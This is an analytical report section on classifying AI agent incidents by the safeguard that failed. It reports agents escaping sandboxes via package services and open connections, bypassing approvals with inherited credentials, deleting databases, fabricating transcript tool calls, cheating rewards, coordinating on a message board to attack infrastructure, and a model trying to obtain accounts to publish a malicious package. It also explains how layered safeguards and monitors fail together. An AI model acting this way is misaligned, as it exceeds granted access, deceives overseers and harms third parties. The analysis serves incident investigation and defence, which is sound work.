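| Hugging Face | Failed: the package service gave agents a route to the internet | Absent: the action review and reasoning monitor that OpenAI used elsewhere | Failed: staff saw warnings in May and June, but the agents kept working | Failed: transcripts lacked some activity and contained false tool calls | OpenAI, with a partial outside review |
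| Anthropic's tests | Failed: the test environment had an open internet connection | Absent: live monitoring and a check of the connection before each run | Absent: a named owner for that check | Failed: the first search of old transcripts missed some runs | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Absent: limits on a connection meant for downloading tools | Absent: live monitoring designed for the test | Absent: a rule on how agents could use the internet | None reported | The institute, with public traces on GitHub |
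| NanoGPT | Failed: the sandbox had a flaw | Absent: monitoring of whole runs | Failed: two instructions conflicted | None reported | OpenAI, with a public pull request |
| Replit | Failed: the freeze left the agent able to change the database | None reported | None reported | None reported | The founder and the agent's own statement |
| Kiro | Failed: the agent inherited an engineer's access | Disputed: the agent bypassed a second approval, or nobody required one | Disputed: AWS may have chosen to give its tools their users' access | None reported | Press reports that Amazon partly denies |

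"None reported" means only that nobody has published evidence of such a failure. The Hugging Face row is full partly because OpenAI published a technical report of more than 30 pages, whereas most of what is known about Replit comes from one customer's complaint. The number of entries depends on how thoroughly people investigated each incident, so Replit having fewer does not show that it had the better boundary.

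The entries in one row can also differ in how strong their evidence is. The review by METR and Redwood Research supports some of the claims in the Hugging Face row about the agents and their transcripts, but the only source for the organisational entry is OpenAI's own account.

Every row has a technical entry because of how the classes are defined. An agent can complete an out-of-scope action only if the action is in *R* and not in *P*, which means that the agent had excess reach. The technical class therefore cannot distinguish one completed incident from another. The important difference is how the agent came to have the excess reach. The institute's staff had granted internet access on purpose, so tighter permissions would have helped. They would not have helped with the NanoGPT agent, which found a flaw that nobody knew about.

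### Why a single primary class is unstable

People who compile statistics often want one label for each incident. The incidents in Anthropic's tests are hard to label this way because, according to Anthropic, several measures could have prevented them or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

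Four investigators who agree on the facts could still classify the incidents differently, depending on the fix each has in mind. One who would close the connection will call them technical, one who would add live monitoring will call them procedural, and one who would write a better prompt will call them organisational. A fourth might prefer the transcript review and call them evidentiary, although a review could have prevented only the later runs.

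Readers of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion also chose different labels. On the day of publication, Axios emphasised the warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. Two days later, the advisory firm IANS published *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI itself concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

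Asking whether the harm would have happened without a given failure does not always identify the primary failure. If the harm required three safeguards to fail, this test picks out all three. It can also pick out none. Suppose the wholesaler's agent could have deleted a customer with either its own login or a password it found in a letter. Removing one would have left the other, so the test picks out neither.

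If investigators record only one class per incident, their choice of class can greatly change the statistics. Suppose a regulator collects 100 incidents, all with a technical failure and 60 with an organisational failure as well. Investigators who always prefer the technical label will report 100 technical incidents and no organisational ones. Those who prefer the organisational label will report 40 technical incidents and 60 organisational ones. If they record every class, both groups will report 100 technical failures and 60 organisational failures.

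Iyer had to choose between two labels when classifying the Air Canada ruling. The case fits "autonomy", because the chatbot invented a policy, and "ownership", because the airline denied responsibility for it. Iyer chose ownership because the question of accountability was sharpest there. That is a sensible reason, but another author could have justified autonomy equally well. A database that allows only one label should at least publish its rule for choosing, such as classifying each incident by the safeguard that failed first.

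### How failures combine

Recording several failures for each incident also makes it possible to ask whether they were connected. Suppose an operator has three safeguards, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%. That is one case in 8,000.

Now add a 1% chance of a single cause that defeats all three. Let *c* be the chance of this common cause, *p* the chance that each safeguard fails on its own, and *n* the number of safeguards. The chance that they all fail is

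*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101.

The combined failure rate is now about 1%, or 81 times as high as before. A fourth safeguard that the same cause can defeat would reduce it only from 1.012% to 1.001%, while one that the cause could not affect would reduce it to about 0.05%. An operator with several layers of protection may therefore gain more from separating them than from adding another.

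A safeguard that is switched off fails every time, so switching off two of the three raises the combined failure rate 400-fold, to 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without its product safeguards is safe only if the environment properly contains the model. The environment must then prevent everything the removed safeguards would have prevented.

Common causes are easy to find in the six incidents. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared a package service and a credential. Agents' separation from each other and from the internet depended on that service, so agents that misused it could defeat both. At Anthropic, the common cause was a mistaken belief that the test environment was sealed. Because of this belief, the prompt gave the models false information, and live monitoring probably seemed less urgent than it was.

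Wang and colleagues argue that the agent in the Kiro case inherited the engineer's place in the approval process along with the engineer's permissions. If so, the inherited access bypassed both the permission limit and the rule requiring a second person's approval. Amazon describes the approval rule differently, but the danger exists wherever an approval system trusts the same login as the system it protects.

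The formula treats failures as chance events, so it underestimates the risk from an agent that looks for weaknesses. The agent may try many safeguards and focus on a shared component that gets it past several of them. OpenAI's agents also told one another what they had found, so a discovery in one run could weaken the safeguards in many others.

OpenAI warns that a series of apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps, so it wants agents to test its defences continuously. An operator can begin more simply by listing the credentials, services, people and assumptions that each safeguard relies on. Anything on more than one list is a possible common cause of failure. If the wholesaler's database permissions, approval screen and log all rely on the sales manager's account, one stolen password could defeat all three.

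### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University provide the most systematic evidence on how to classify agent incidents. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They date their copy to 17 June 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed the four test incidents in the table. Of the six cases, they discuss only Replit and Kiro.

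The search covered incidents involving any of 98 known agent products, records tagged "agentic", and records with "agent" or "bot" in the title. It returned 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. Screening then removed 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695.

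The databases are far from complete. One listed 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other listed 16, but only six appeared in both. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), while the databases together contain only 30. The true total is probably higher than 53, because both databases rely on published reports and tend to miss the same incidents.

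Wang and colleagues built their categories from the incidents instead of starting with a theory. They briefly described what had gone wrong in each of 200 randomly chosen cases, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times. They identified 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. High autonomy means that the agent makes and acts on decisions while the user only delegates, approves or observes.

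| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Share at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 28% |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 18% |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 50% |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 44% |
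| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 35% |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 25% |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 90% |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to regain control does not work | 42 | 40% |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 48% |
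| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 23% |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 64% |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on the agent too much | 54 | 9% |

The counts total 1,142, an average of 1.6 modes per incident, so giving each incident only one label would have discarded a lot of information.

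To test the categories, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If the coders agree on a share *a* of incidents and would agree on a share *e* by chance, then

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The lowest value was 0.74, for behavioural drift, and the highest was 0.93, for unclear agent role. Boundary violation scored 0.89. If the coders used that label as often as the full study does, they would agree on about 53% of incidents by chance, so 0.89 corresponds to actual agreement on about 95%. The same calculation gives 96% for behavioural drift, which scored lower because the label is so rare that the coders would agree on 85% of incidents by chance.

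These results are good, but the two coders had developed the definitions together, so the test does not show that other people would apply them in the same way. The four boundary classes have not been tested this way. Two people who had not worked on the classes could code the same 50 incident reports, and low agreement on a class would be a reason to rewrite its question.

All 12 modes appeared in both the 453 low-autonomy and the 242 high-autonomy incidents. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. A low-autonomy agent typically produces something wrong that a person might still reject, whereas a high-autonomy agent may already have acted. For example, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

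High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of both the collection and the boundary violations, so the published incidents provide no evidence that boundary violations are a special problem of highly autonomous agents. The finding that all 12 modes occur at both autonomy levels is weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues developed the modes mainly from low-autonomy cases. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products.

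Neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, or whether there was a checkpoint. They also omit whether anyone could undo the result and who was harmed. Because checkpoints aren't recorded, someone applying the four classes would often have to return to the original news reports to look for a procedural failure.

None of the study's 12 modes corresponds directly to an organisational failure, because they describe what happens between an agent and the people around it, not how a company assigns decisions. The four boundary classes do not cover unhealthy dependency or behavioural drift.

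### What other classifications classify

Microsoft's and OWASP's classifications have a different purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's AI red team based its 2025 classification on threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. The classification groups failures by their effect on safe operation and includes bypassing the person who should approve an action. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, lists threats to agent systems. Iyer gives prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the agent reads), tool misuse, excessive agency and privilege escalation as examples from technical lists of this kind.

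Suppose a letter to the wholesaler contains such an instruction, and the agent emails the customer table to a stranger. An OWASP-style list would classify the attack as prompt injection. Microsoft's approach would focus on how the failure affected the system's safe operation. Wang and colleagues would probably record a boundary violation. The four boundary classes would cover the agent's ability to email the table, the lack of any required approval for the message, and any other safeguard that should have prevented or revealed the disclosure.

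Threat lists are more useful before deployment, because they can include attacks that nobody has yet carried out. A classification based on incidents cannot include those attacks, but its categories describe things that have happened. Iyer objects that technical lists classify threats to a system rather than responsibilities within a team. This is fair, though a list of threats can still help a manager decide which responsibilities to assign.

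Iyer's own scheme has six clusters: security, privacy, autonomy, change, ownership, and failures where one system treats another's uncertain output as fact. Iyer places the Replit deletion under autonomy, while Wang and colleagues use it as an example of insufficient control. The two labels are compatible because Iyer focuses on the agent taking an irreversible action outside its declared scope, and Wang and colleagues focus on the user's instructions failing to constrain the agent.

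### Is the agent's behaviour the real failure?

All four boundary classes could miss the main problem, which may be the agent's own behaviour. One might expect an agent that understands its task to leave other people's systems alone even if they are poorly secured, just as a person who finds an office unlocked is not entitled to empty the safe. On this view, weak safeguards only gave the agent an opportunity to behave badly.

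Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's account, which identifies four patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face intrusion: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

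Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical". Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents had access to the same services as the ones that attacked, so the boundary alone cannot explain why some joined and others refused.

Anthropic took a different view of its own incidents in July, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, while Claude had used an open connection. This difference shows how hard each boundary was to cross, but not how willing the models were to cross it. Anthropic's stronger argument was that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had reason to believe this.

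To publish its malicious package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a telephone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number before finding an email provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic already said in July that these efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. By September, it placed more of the blame on the models.

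Sohail and Haider put more weight on the system around the model, treating unsafe actions in business software mainly as a problem of execution architecture. They ask how well that architecture prevents damage when a model makes a mistake. Their trials support the approach for ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong record, but do not show that it would contain an agent that searches for flaws in the architecture itself.

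A simple model helps to separate the two positions. Let *a* be the chance that an agent attempts an out-of-scope action during a run, and *b* the chance that the boundary fails to stop the attempt. The chance that the agent completes an out-of-scope action is then

*a* × *b*.

If an agent attempts to cross a boundary in 10% of runs and the boundary misses 5% of attempts, a breach occurs in 0.5% of runs. Cutting either rate to a tenth reduces this to 0.05%. The attempt and the miss are both causes, because a breach requires both.

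The evidence supports including both the model and its deployment. When the UK institute ran seven models in the same evaluation, five took no out-of-scope actions, which suggests that changing the model can make a difference, although the runs were not fully independent. The deployment matters too, since OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from changing the instructions and software around a model. That reduction is hard to attribute to the boundary or the agent alone, because a system prompt is part of the boundary but works by changing the agent's behaviour.

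The two numbers are also connected. A more capable agent may find flaws that a weaker one would miss, which raises *b*, and finding an open route may make it more likely to attempt a breach, which raises *a*. A developer can work on both by retraining the model and securing its environment. The wholesaler cannot retrain the model, so it has to concentrate on permissions, approvals and instructions, or choose another model. A boundary classification helps such an operator identify repairs it can make. But a developer that treated the boundary as the whole explanation would leave a dangerous tendency in the model for the next deployment.

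### What the four classes leave out

The four classes do not record why an agent acted. Investigators could add a field for this, with entries such as a mistaken belief, conflicting instructions, an attempt to cheat or a message from another agent. They would need better evidence than a list of actions, because a deletion, for example, could have any of these causes. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

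The four classes also omit harm that an agent causes while acting within its mandate. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to give away stock and cut prices to zero, and it bought a live fish before the business went broke. If its mandate allowed it to set prices and order goods, much of this was bad judgement and involved no boundary failure.

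Some systems cause harm without an agent making a bad decision. Iyer cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system treated people's averaged income as their actual income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The average came from a simple calculation rather than an AI model, but an agent's estimate could cause the same problem if another program accepted it as fact. This could happen even if every program stayed within its permissions.

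The classes also do not measure severity. The NanoGPT and Hugging Face incidents have similar entries in three of the four columns, but the first disclosed a training method and the second gave agents control of another company's production systems. To compare their severity, a database would need separate fields for the damage, whether it was reversible, and whom it affected.
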